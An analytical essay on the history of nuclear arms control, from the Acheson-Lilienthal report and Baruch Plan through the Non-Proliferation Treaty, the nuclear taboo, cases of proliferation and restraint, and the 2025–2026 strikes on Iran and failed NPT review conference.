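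Governments have also varied in how much they keep secret. Days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that General Groves supported publication, partly to mark the limit of what anyone could disclose. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

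Winner's argument is about how a state manages its own weapons. It does not rule out handing them to somebody else, which American officials proposed in 1946.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee asked a board of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The other three members were industrial managers. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which most people call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

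The consultants began from the fact that mining uranium, enriching it and running a reactor are much the same whether the aim is electricity or bombs. If states owned the plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge the states' intentions. That would take a great many foreign inspectors, and few good physicists would want to do police work. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

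*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would mine the uranium, run the enrichment plants and larger reactors, and do its own weapons research so that nobody got ahead of it. It would also own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, so an inspector who found a government running its own uranium mine would have found a violation, whatever the mine was for.

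States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed no state would be left with most of them. The consultants thought a government that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs, which would give the other members time to go to war to stop it.

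Two of their technical assumptions were wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the kind of denaturing they had in mind is not technically possible. Uranium also turned out to be more widespread than they thought in 1946. An Authority set up on these terms would have needed far more inspection than its designers hoped, so the scheme might not have lasted even if every government had signed.

### What Baruch changed

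President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, mainly because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and the plan he presented on 14 June 1946 differed from theirs.

Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had deliberately left punishment out because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union and thought penalties were a political question for others to settle. Baruch also left mines in national or private hands under the Authority's supervision, after mining executives lobbied him. He insisted on starting with a survey of uranium resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up very little.

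OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the consultants' plan. Zaidi and Dafoe count several, including the opening survey. The official history's view is defensible on the survey, because the consultants had also made control of raw materials an early step and had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. So even if Truman had sent their plan to the United Nations unaltered, the Soviet Union could still have objected to the order of the steps.

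Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and, within three months, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had. They would then discuss how to check compliance.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them, but not the mines | States keep them |
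| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Ban on bombs |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up late, at a date still to be agreed | The same | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | The scheme gives early warning, with no stated penalty | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |

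At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report built on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block the plan because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Commission approved a second report in September 1947 despite Soviet opposition. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the majority plan in the Security Council. The General Assembly endorsed it that year by 40 votes to 6 but had no power to enforce it. The Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

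### Could a different offer have succeeded?

Baruch is easy to blame. He knew little about atomic energy, appointed friends who knew no more, and defended his position on the veto so loudly that he could hardly retreat from it. Critics at the time, including Acheson, thought the veto was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help. A more skilful negotiator would have dropped the demand.

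But Zaidi and Dafoe think this would probably have made no difference. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about, and any negotiator would have faced two of them.

One such choice was the order of the steps toward international control. If control required five stages, each with a 20% chance of breaking down, the parties would complete all five only about a third of the time. The American plan put Soviet disclosure first, so in most of the other cases the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first and might then have found that nobody could agree on inspection. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American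 ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He objected that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

The other problem was inspection. Inspectors thorough enough to find a hidden bomb plant would also have learned where the Soviet Union kept its factories and how badly the war had damaged the country. American planners could have used this to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

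They do list some circumstances in which control might have succeeded:

- the Soviet Union settles for junior status;
- the two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia;
- they have equal conventional and nuclear forces, which would make a symmetrical bargain easier;
- their leaders worry far more about a long arms race;
- the United States stops the Soviet programme by force.

Most of these would have required a different postwar world, so by Lebow's standard they are closer to miracles than to realistic changes.

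Stalin's early death is a less far-fetched way of getting a more accommodating Soviet Union. He was 66 and fell seriously ill in October 1945. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died that autumn, his successors might have taken a softer line towards the United States. After he died in March 1953, his successors soon helped to end the Korean War and later withdrew Soviet troops from Austria. But they kept the bomb and tested a far more powerful one in August 1953. The comparison is imperfect because successors in 1945 would have had no bomb to give up. Still, it suggests that new leaders could have eased the rivalry without agreeing to international control.

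### Stalin's decision and American confidence

Sceptics answer more simply that Stalin had already decided. The historian David Holloway's Wilson Center article, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, dates Stalin's crash atomic programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. It also describes cables from Stalin's papers that at first sight suggest some flexibility. In November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned Stalin that Americans were attacking the Soviet disarmament proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days.

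Holloway thinks this shows careful diplomacy, but not necessarily a belief that agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a coherent counter-proposal helped him do that. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Hindsight may have made Gromyko more certain than he was in 1946, so the date of the crash programme is better evidence. It is not conclusive either, since a government can start a programme and later trade it away. But Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin would probably not have accepted any form of international control, and he also strongly opposed foreign inspectors.

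American officials were hardly more willing. The United States had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last. Groves predicted about twenty years, while the scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted three or four. If more people had believed Bush and Conant, an agreement would have looked more valuable, but it would still have needed Stalin's consent.

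There may have been a better chance to prevent an arms race in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks before the bomb existed. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made a good impression, but he had mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have given little away, but we can only guess whether it would have earned any trust.

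The evidence therefore does not support the common claim that the world narrowly missed international control in 1946. It is easier to show that the United States could have chosen preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe name several senior generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, who favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. By 1950 some members of Congress were talking about preventive war too. But the public was tired of war, many policymakers thought an attack contrary to American principles, and overconfidence about the American nuclear monopoly made the matter seem less urgent. Such a war might also have failed because the American arsenal was small. Still, Truman could have started one without Stalin's agreement, which international control would have required.

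### The norm against using nuclear weapons

Each government has also been able to decide on its own not to use the bomb. Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to feel bound by a norm against using nuclear weapons first. She looks at what officials said when they considered using the bomb, and at wars in which fear of nuclear retaliation was weak, because inferring the norm from the absence of nuclear war alone would be circular.

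During the Korean War, from 1950 to 1953, the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had very few. American planners had practical reasons to hold back, including a shortage of suitable targets and a wish to save bombs for a war in Europe. But Tannenwald finds that officials also complained about moral and political opinion. In March 1953, Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Their agreement is good evidence that the norm existed, because they wanted it gone and had no reason to exaggerate its strength. That October, the United States adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions. So the most powerful government in the world aimed to make the use of nuclear weapons routine, but did not succeed.

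The United States lost about 58,000 people in Vietnam fighting an enemy without nuclear weapons, but it did not use its own. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, so fear of retaliation may explain some of this restraint. Physicists who studied the use of nuclear weapons in the war for the Pentagon also found that it would bring little military advantage and might invite attacks on American bases. Tannenwald thinks these reasons don't fully explain the restraint, because senior officials often treated nuclear use as unthinkable before anyone had calculated its effects. Richard Nixon was less inhibited, and in April 1972 he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than settle for the options Kissinger was describing. Kissinger answered that this would be too much, and Nixon did not pursue it.

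The 1991 Gulf War is the clearest case for telling the norm apart from deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally likely to use them on its behalf. President George H. W. Bush publicly hinted at terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical weapons, but he and his advisers had privately decided not to respond with nuclear ones. However, they also gave up very little military advantage by holding back, because precision-guided conventional bombs worked better. Colin Powell, the senior American officer, had a study done of nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces, and it found that seriously damaging even one dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

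This problem affects all of Tannenwald's cases to some degree. The best test of the norm would be a war in which nuclear weapons promised a great advantage, the enemy could not retaliate and conventional weapons were failing. No American president since 1945 has clearly been in that situation. Her evidence shows that the norm influenced what leaders discussed and how they justified themselves, but it's harder to tell whether they would ever have decided differently without it, given their other reasons for restraint.

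### How deep the aversion goes

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to create the missing test with survey experiments. In "Atomic Aversion" (2013), they told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a nuclear strike and a conventional strike, each expected to kill the same number of civilians. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did.

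Sagan and Valentino used a scenario with higher stakes in "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017). The United States is at war with Iran and can either continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill two million.

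If a taboo means refusing to weigh advantages and disadvantages, most of these Americans didn't have one. They seem to have avoided nuclear weapons mainly when an alternative worked just as well.

Tannenwald's defenders can reply that she was writing about leaders, and that survey respondents do not have to live with the decision. The scenarios also give success rates that no president would know, and include little about how allies would react or whether other states would follow the example. Such concerns helped make real officials hesitate. These are fair objections to using the surveys to predict what a president would do, but the results still make it doubtful that voters would restrain a president who wanted to use the bomb.

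The restraint therefore depends more on choice than the word "taboo" suggests. If it rests mostly on the habits of a few leaders and their advisers, different people in those jobs could end it.

### Weapons that nobody built

Governments also choose which weapons to develop. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that states have delayed, dropped or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time considered inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

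A technology can stay unbuilt for reasons that have little to do with restraint. In 1954 Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, more than 600,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but it's hard to see what a military would have done with it. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961, by which time long-range missiles could do the same job without flying a reactor over populated areas. These cases show that states don't build everything they can, but not that a state will give up a weapon it badly wants.

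The neutron bomb is a better test, since the American military did want it. It kills mainly by radiation and does less blast damage than other nuclear weapons of similar size, which made it attractive for stopping Soviet tanks in Germany. After protests in Europe, President Carter postponed production in 1978. He was plainly free to do so, but his decision lasted only three years, until President Reagan ordered production in 1981. Even then, European opposition helped keep the finished weapons in the United States.

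Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons has lasted much longer, for more than fifty years. The United States had a working programme and stocks of several agents, which it destroyed. Most states later joined a treaty banning such weapons, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it too, then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. Nixon could decide what the United States kept in its arsenal, but he could not make the Soviet Union give up its weapons.

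## Why fewer states than forecast built nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons could stay rare only if dozens of governments each decided not to build them, and in the early 1960s few American officials expected that. President Kennedy told a press conference in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as twenty-five nuclear powers, but today there are nine.

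### The forecast and the count

A month earlier Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had sent him a secret memorandum on how far nuclear weapons might spread. It listed eight countries that would probably be able to make them within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel probably had one by 1967, and India exploded a device in 1974. The other five never built one. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, built weapons later. All three had less industry than Canada or West Germany but more reason to fear having to fight alone.

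The memorandum was therefore a fair guide to which states could build a bomb, but it did poorly at predicting which of them would. Kennedy had qualified his warning with the words "unless we are successful", referring to efforts such as the test ban talks. His warning may have helped to prevent the spread he predicted by pushing governments to negotiate, but only if the agreements that followed changed some government's decision about building a bomb.

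Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine countries with nuclear weapons. The ten do not include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia but never built their own.

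Other datasets classify states differently. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) separate exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons, and put Sweden only in the first group. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) distinguish only between having a programme and having weapons, and count Sweden as having had a programme. India's acquisition can be dated to 1974, when it tested a device, or to the late 1980s, when it had weapons it could deliver. In a statistical study of ten acquisitions, recoding one or two cases can change the result.

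### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It was much less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, since it lets states keep their own nuclear plants under inspection. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members also get some assurance that their neighbours aren't building a bomb, which for many was probably worth more than either the right to technology or the promise on disarmament.

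The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise mainly by keeping accounts. Each non-nuclear member declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, then attach seals and install cameras to track it between visits. The agency defines a "significant quantity", the amount from which somebody might make one bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If that much goes missing in a form nearly ready for use in a bomb, inspectors aim to notice within about a month.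 They can't prevent a theft or stop a state that decides to build a bomb, but they can report what they find to the agency's board, which may refer the state to the UN Security Council.

Checking the nuclear material a state declares doesn't reveal a secret plant. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s while it ran a large hidden enrichment programme, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and wipe surfaces for dust. A few particles of uranium in that dust can reveal enrichment.

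Export rules restrict sales of the equipment. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree not to sell reactors, enrichment plants and similar items to a non-nuclear state unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, they added goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as precise machine tools and special steels. The rules are voluntary, and in 2008 the group made an exception for India. A. Q. Khan's network evaded them partly by having components made in countries with weak controls.

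### Did most states lack the ability?

The cost and difficulty of producing fissile material explain why most of the world's poorer countries had no bomb in 1975, but not why Canada and West Germany had none. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) found that about thirty countries had built some facility for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, roughly three times as many as ever had a bomb, although many of these facilities were only laboratories.

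In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans instead blames technical failure on poor management. He points out that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 failed, though equipment and knowledge had become easier to get. Those that succeeded took about seventeen years on average, compared with about seven for successful projects begun before 1970. Building a bomb requires thousands of skilled people who report problems honestly and follow their own professional judgement. Rulers in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, demand impossible deadlines, promote loyal people and frighten the rest. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein jailed one of his leading nuclear scientists and later needed him to return to the programme.

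Bad management fits Iraq and Libya well as an explanation, but safeguards and export rules could also have caused the slowdown. Unlike the Manhattan Project, programmes begun after 1970 usually had to hide from inspectors and buy parts through front companies. A centrifuge programme that must smuggle its steel will be slow even under good managers. Hymans's numbers can't separate these effects from those of bad management.

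Whatever the cause, a slow programme gives other governments more time to act, as Dennis points out. For example, an ally has longer to make threats.

### Allies that protect and threaten

Several statistical studies find that states under a powerful ally's protection are less likely to seek a bomb. Singh and Way found this in 2004, and also found that states with long-standing rivals are much more likely to seek one. Bleek and Eric Lorber confirmed the effect of security guarantees in 2014. Such guarantees could explain why Italy, Japan, Canada and West Germany, half of McNamara's list, never built a bomb.

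How protection works is less clear, but South Korea's case suggests that it both reassures the ally and gives the protector something to take away. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country, and President Park Chung Hee soon began a secret weapons programme. He negotiated to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. After India's nuclear test, American officials looked harder at such purchases and discovered the programme. They warned Park that he was putting the whole relationship at risk, including American support for his civilian reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French deal early in 1976. When President Carter then announced that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, South Korean interest in a bomb revived. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

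Throughout those years, South Korea had able engineers and a dangerous neighbour, and Park, a military ruler, faced no strong domestic opposition to a bomb. But American policy changed. South Korea started the programme because the United States weakened its commitment to protect it, and stopped because the United States threatened to withdraw the rest. A threat to abandon an ally only works if the ally still expects protection, so a protector that withdraws also loses its means of pressure.

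Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions are more effective against nuclear programmes than people often say, because the list of sanctioned states leaves out those that the threat of sanctions deterred. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened to cut off aid to states that pursue the bomb, which gives governments that depend on the United States a reason never to start. The states that go ahead anyway, such as North Korea, have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them. The successes are hard to count because they are mostly programmes that were never started.

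### Leaders who changed their minds

Sweden had no formal ally, so a security guarantee is a less obvious explanation for its restraint. It began research on a bomb soon after 1945 and planned reactors that could produce plutonium for it. Many officers wanted the weapon, but the governing Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's federation firmly opposed, and the government put off the decision for about a decade. By the time Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, support for a bomb had faded. The decision wasn't purely domestic, since American officials had discouraged the project and Swedish planners probably assumed that the West would help in a war. Still, Sweden was capable of building a bomb and, after years of debate, decided that it would be safer and better off without one.

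South Africa is a clearer test because it succeeded in building nuclear weapons. It had no ally willing to protect it, and from 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet equipment were fighting in nearby Angola. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Both superpowers objected, and South Africa abandoned the site but kept developing the bomb. It built six and had parts of a seventh. In 1989 its new president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered the programme's end. Workers took the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

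Technical difficulty hadn't stopped South Africa from building bombs, and superpower pressure had stopped only the test. Around 1989, Cuba agreed to leave Angola, and de Klerk set out to end apartheid and the country's isolation, and the bombs were an obstacle to that. Some suspect he also didn't want to leave them to a government led by the African National Congress. Because the foreign threat shrank just as domestic aims changed, it's unclear which change alone would have been enough to make South Africa give up its bombs.

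In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen generalises the domestic explanation. She argues that governments that rely on exports and foreign investment have more to lose from a weapons programme than governments that pursue economic self-sufficiency. That fits South Korea, Taiwan and de Klerk's South Africa, which gave up their weapons programmes, and the more isolated North Korea, which built the bomb. Israel, which trades widely and has had the bomb for about sixty years, fits less well.

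### Does the treaty restrain anyone?

Very few members of the NPT have built a bomb, but that is weak evidence that the treaty works, because states that never wanted a bomb had no reason to stay out. Suppose there are 100 states, of which 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons. Of the other 20, half will start a programme whether or not they join the treaty. All 80 join, together with 6 of the 20. Then 3 of the 86 members start a programme, or about 3%, compared with 7 of the 14 non-members, or 50%. Non-members are about fourteen times as likely to start a programme, even though the treaty has no effect in this example.

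Jo and Gartzke found that members of the treaty were less likely to start programmes, but that the treaty did not seem to have reduced proliferation across the world as a whole. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' records on other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments, then compared members with similarly inclined non-members. Membership still went with a lower chance of pursuing weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a state's record on other treaties may not reveal its private interest in a bomb. Mark Bell (2015) gives another reason for caution, because he found that few of the many proposed causes of proliferation he tested helped much in predicting cases outside the data used to identify those causes.

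The Non-Proliferation Treaty may matter most as a tool for pressure. American officials could ask South Korea to ratify it, which was easier than asking for a promise that no inspectors would check. They could also tell every ally that the others had accepted the same limit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) describe the system as collusion between the superpowers, with each restraining its own side. If so, the treaty and superpower pressure are partly the same explanation.

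Ukraine's experience in the early 1990s supports this combined view. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range warheads and an even larger number of smaller ones were on Ukrainian soil. This removed the main technical barrier, obtaining fissile material. But Moscow still controlled the launch codes, and the factories that maintained the warheads were in Russia. Some members of parliament wanted to keep the weapons. The United States and Russia both insisted that Ukraine give them up, and Ukraine, whose economy was collapsing, badly needed Western recognition and money. The NPT also did not allow new nuclear-weapon states, so Ukraine could only join as a non-nuclear state or stay outside with India, Israel and Pakistan. It joined in December 1994 in return for reactor fuel, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect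 its borders. The last warheads left in 1996.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The invasion shows that the assurances were worth very little, and many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept its bombs. By Waltz's reasoning, Russia would have been much more cautious towards a nuclear-armed neighbour. But Ukraine may not have had a safe way to keep the arsenal. It would have needed to replace the codes and learn to maintain the warheads, with little money and two hostile great powers watching, and Russia might have attacked sooner.

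### North Korea and the use of force

Nearly every measure described here failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea left the NPT and in 2006 tested a bomb with a yield equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. It has since tested much larger ones.

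North Korea was poor, its rulers governed by fear, and its engineers needed more than twenty years to build a bomb. Hymans's theory explains the delay and the feeble first test, but not the eventual success. The alliance explanation fits better, because North Korea lost its Soviet protector in 1991 and its remaining ally, China, established relations with South Korea the next year. North Korea also traded so little that other countries had little economic leverage over it. Inspectors gave a clear warning more than a decade before the test, but the response failed.

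One way to stop a weapons programme is to bomb it. The Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's reactor in 1994 but held back, largely because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Israel has struck less dangerous targets, destroying an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria is not known to have tried again, but Iraq did. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources in 2011 that the raid turned an unfocused effort into a determined secret weapons programme. War and intrusive inspections ended that programme in 1991. Force can therefore destroy a single plant, but a government that keeps its scientists and gains a stronger motive may rebuild in secret.

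### Iran after the strikes

Iran is now the largest test of whether force can stop a state from building nuclear weapons. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited its enrichment to 3.67% and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began breaking the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, a Hürriyet Daily News report on the IAEA's findings. This stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. Iran had already done most of the work of enrichment, since natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 60% has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235.

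Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States joined the attack. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). On the evidence so far, bombing has set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by well over a year.

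The attacks left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear material. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran has not told them what became of the 440 kg of 60% uranium. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and in November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This does not prove that Iran has a secret bomb programme, but ten bombs' worth of 60% uranium would fit in a few vehicles, and finishing the enrichment would take a far smaller plant than the ones that Israel and the United States destroyed. Inspectors might now miss a move towards weapons that they would probably have noticed within weeks before the war.

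The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) argues that no civilian purpose could justify such a stock, and that Iran cannot legally suspend inspections. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered in late November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Both positions have some merit, since Iran was already failing to explain undeclared material before the first strike, and the strikes hit plants that inspectors had been visiting.

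The strikes may also have strengthened the case for a bomb inside Iran. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman's complaint that membership had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes. Officials still say their policy is not to build weapons, as Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* notes, though they call leaving the treaty a possible response to further threats. Vesti.bg (2026) reported that on 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said it would pass an exit law as soon as the leadership decided on one.

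For years Iran could have enriched uranium to weapons grade but chose to stop just short. Technical difficulty doesn't explain that choice. Fear of attack and hope of trading the programme for sanctions relief might, but Iran has now been attacked anyway. If it still doesn't build a bomb once it can, that will suggest its leaders' own calculations explain more of its restraint than people usually assume. If it builds one in secret, its case will look more like that of Iraq, which secretly pursued a bomb after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

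### The failed review conference

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 produced no agreed outcome. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final deadlock largely to a line declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats interviewed for the article said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the line and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, never put the document to a decision.

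Iran was part of the trouble, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five agreed on little else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version no longer called for a successor to New START, the expired treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and did not mention North Korea.

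Conferences had also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no rush for the bomb followed. But Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three in a row had never failed before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's legal obligations remain, and warned its five nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs.

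Her warning is reasonable, but the treaty's history gives it only modest support. The five have disappointed the other members on disarmament for more than fifty years, and the one state to announce its withdrawal did so for different reasons. Most members seem to stay because they don't want a bomb, don't want their neighbours to have one, or fear the consequences of leaving, and none of those reasons depends on a conference document. The treaty is in more serious trouble when inspectors can be shut out for a year and a half, because members can then no longer be sure that their neighbours aren't building a bomb.

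### Allies that might want their own

If alliances have kept many capable states from building the bomb, doubts about American protection should make some of them reconsider. In March 2025 Polish prime minister Donald Tusk told parliament that his country should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. South Korea's debate is older and more open. The Korea Times' *Less than 40% of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026) describes a July poll in which a record 61.1% supported a South Korean bomb, up from 51.8% a year earlier. A Gallup Korea poll in August found 65% in favour and 30% against. Kim (2026) reports that 60% of the governing Democratic Party's supporters were in favour, so the idea is no longer confined to the right.

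The alliance is under strain. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed* reports that President Trump has ordered cuts to joint exercises and that his administration has suggested withdrawing some troops. This resembles the early 1970s. But in the same July poll, the share of South Koreans who think dialogue and compromise with North Korea's government are impossible rose from 66.5% to 78.3%. Support for a bomb may therefore have grown as much because of the threat from North Korea as because of doubts about the United States.

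Public support also does not necessarily lead to a weapons programme. In 2022 a survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71% of South Koreans in favour of their country having nuclear weapons, and no programme followed. The institute behind the July poll cautioned that its question left out the costs and diplomatic pressure that a bomb would bring. These could be heavy, because South Korea gets nearly a third of its electricity from reactors that depend on imported enriched uranium, and its suppliers could cut it off if it left the treaty. In the American survey that the JoongAng Daily describes, 71% of respondents would send troops to defend South Korea against an invasion from the North, and the same share opposed its having its own bomb.

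## What treaties did to arsenals, and what followed their lapse

Few states have built nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union built enough for the worst kind of war. The United States had a handful of atomic bombs at the end of 1945 and about 300 in 1950. The US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the US peak at 31,255 warheads, in 1967. The Soviet Union started later and kept adding warheads for longer. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, Kristensen and colleagues estimate, and has since fallen by 83%, to 12,187.

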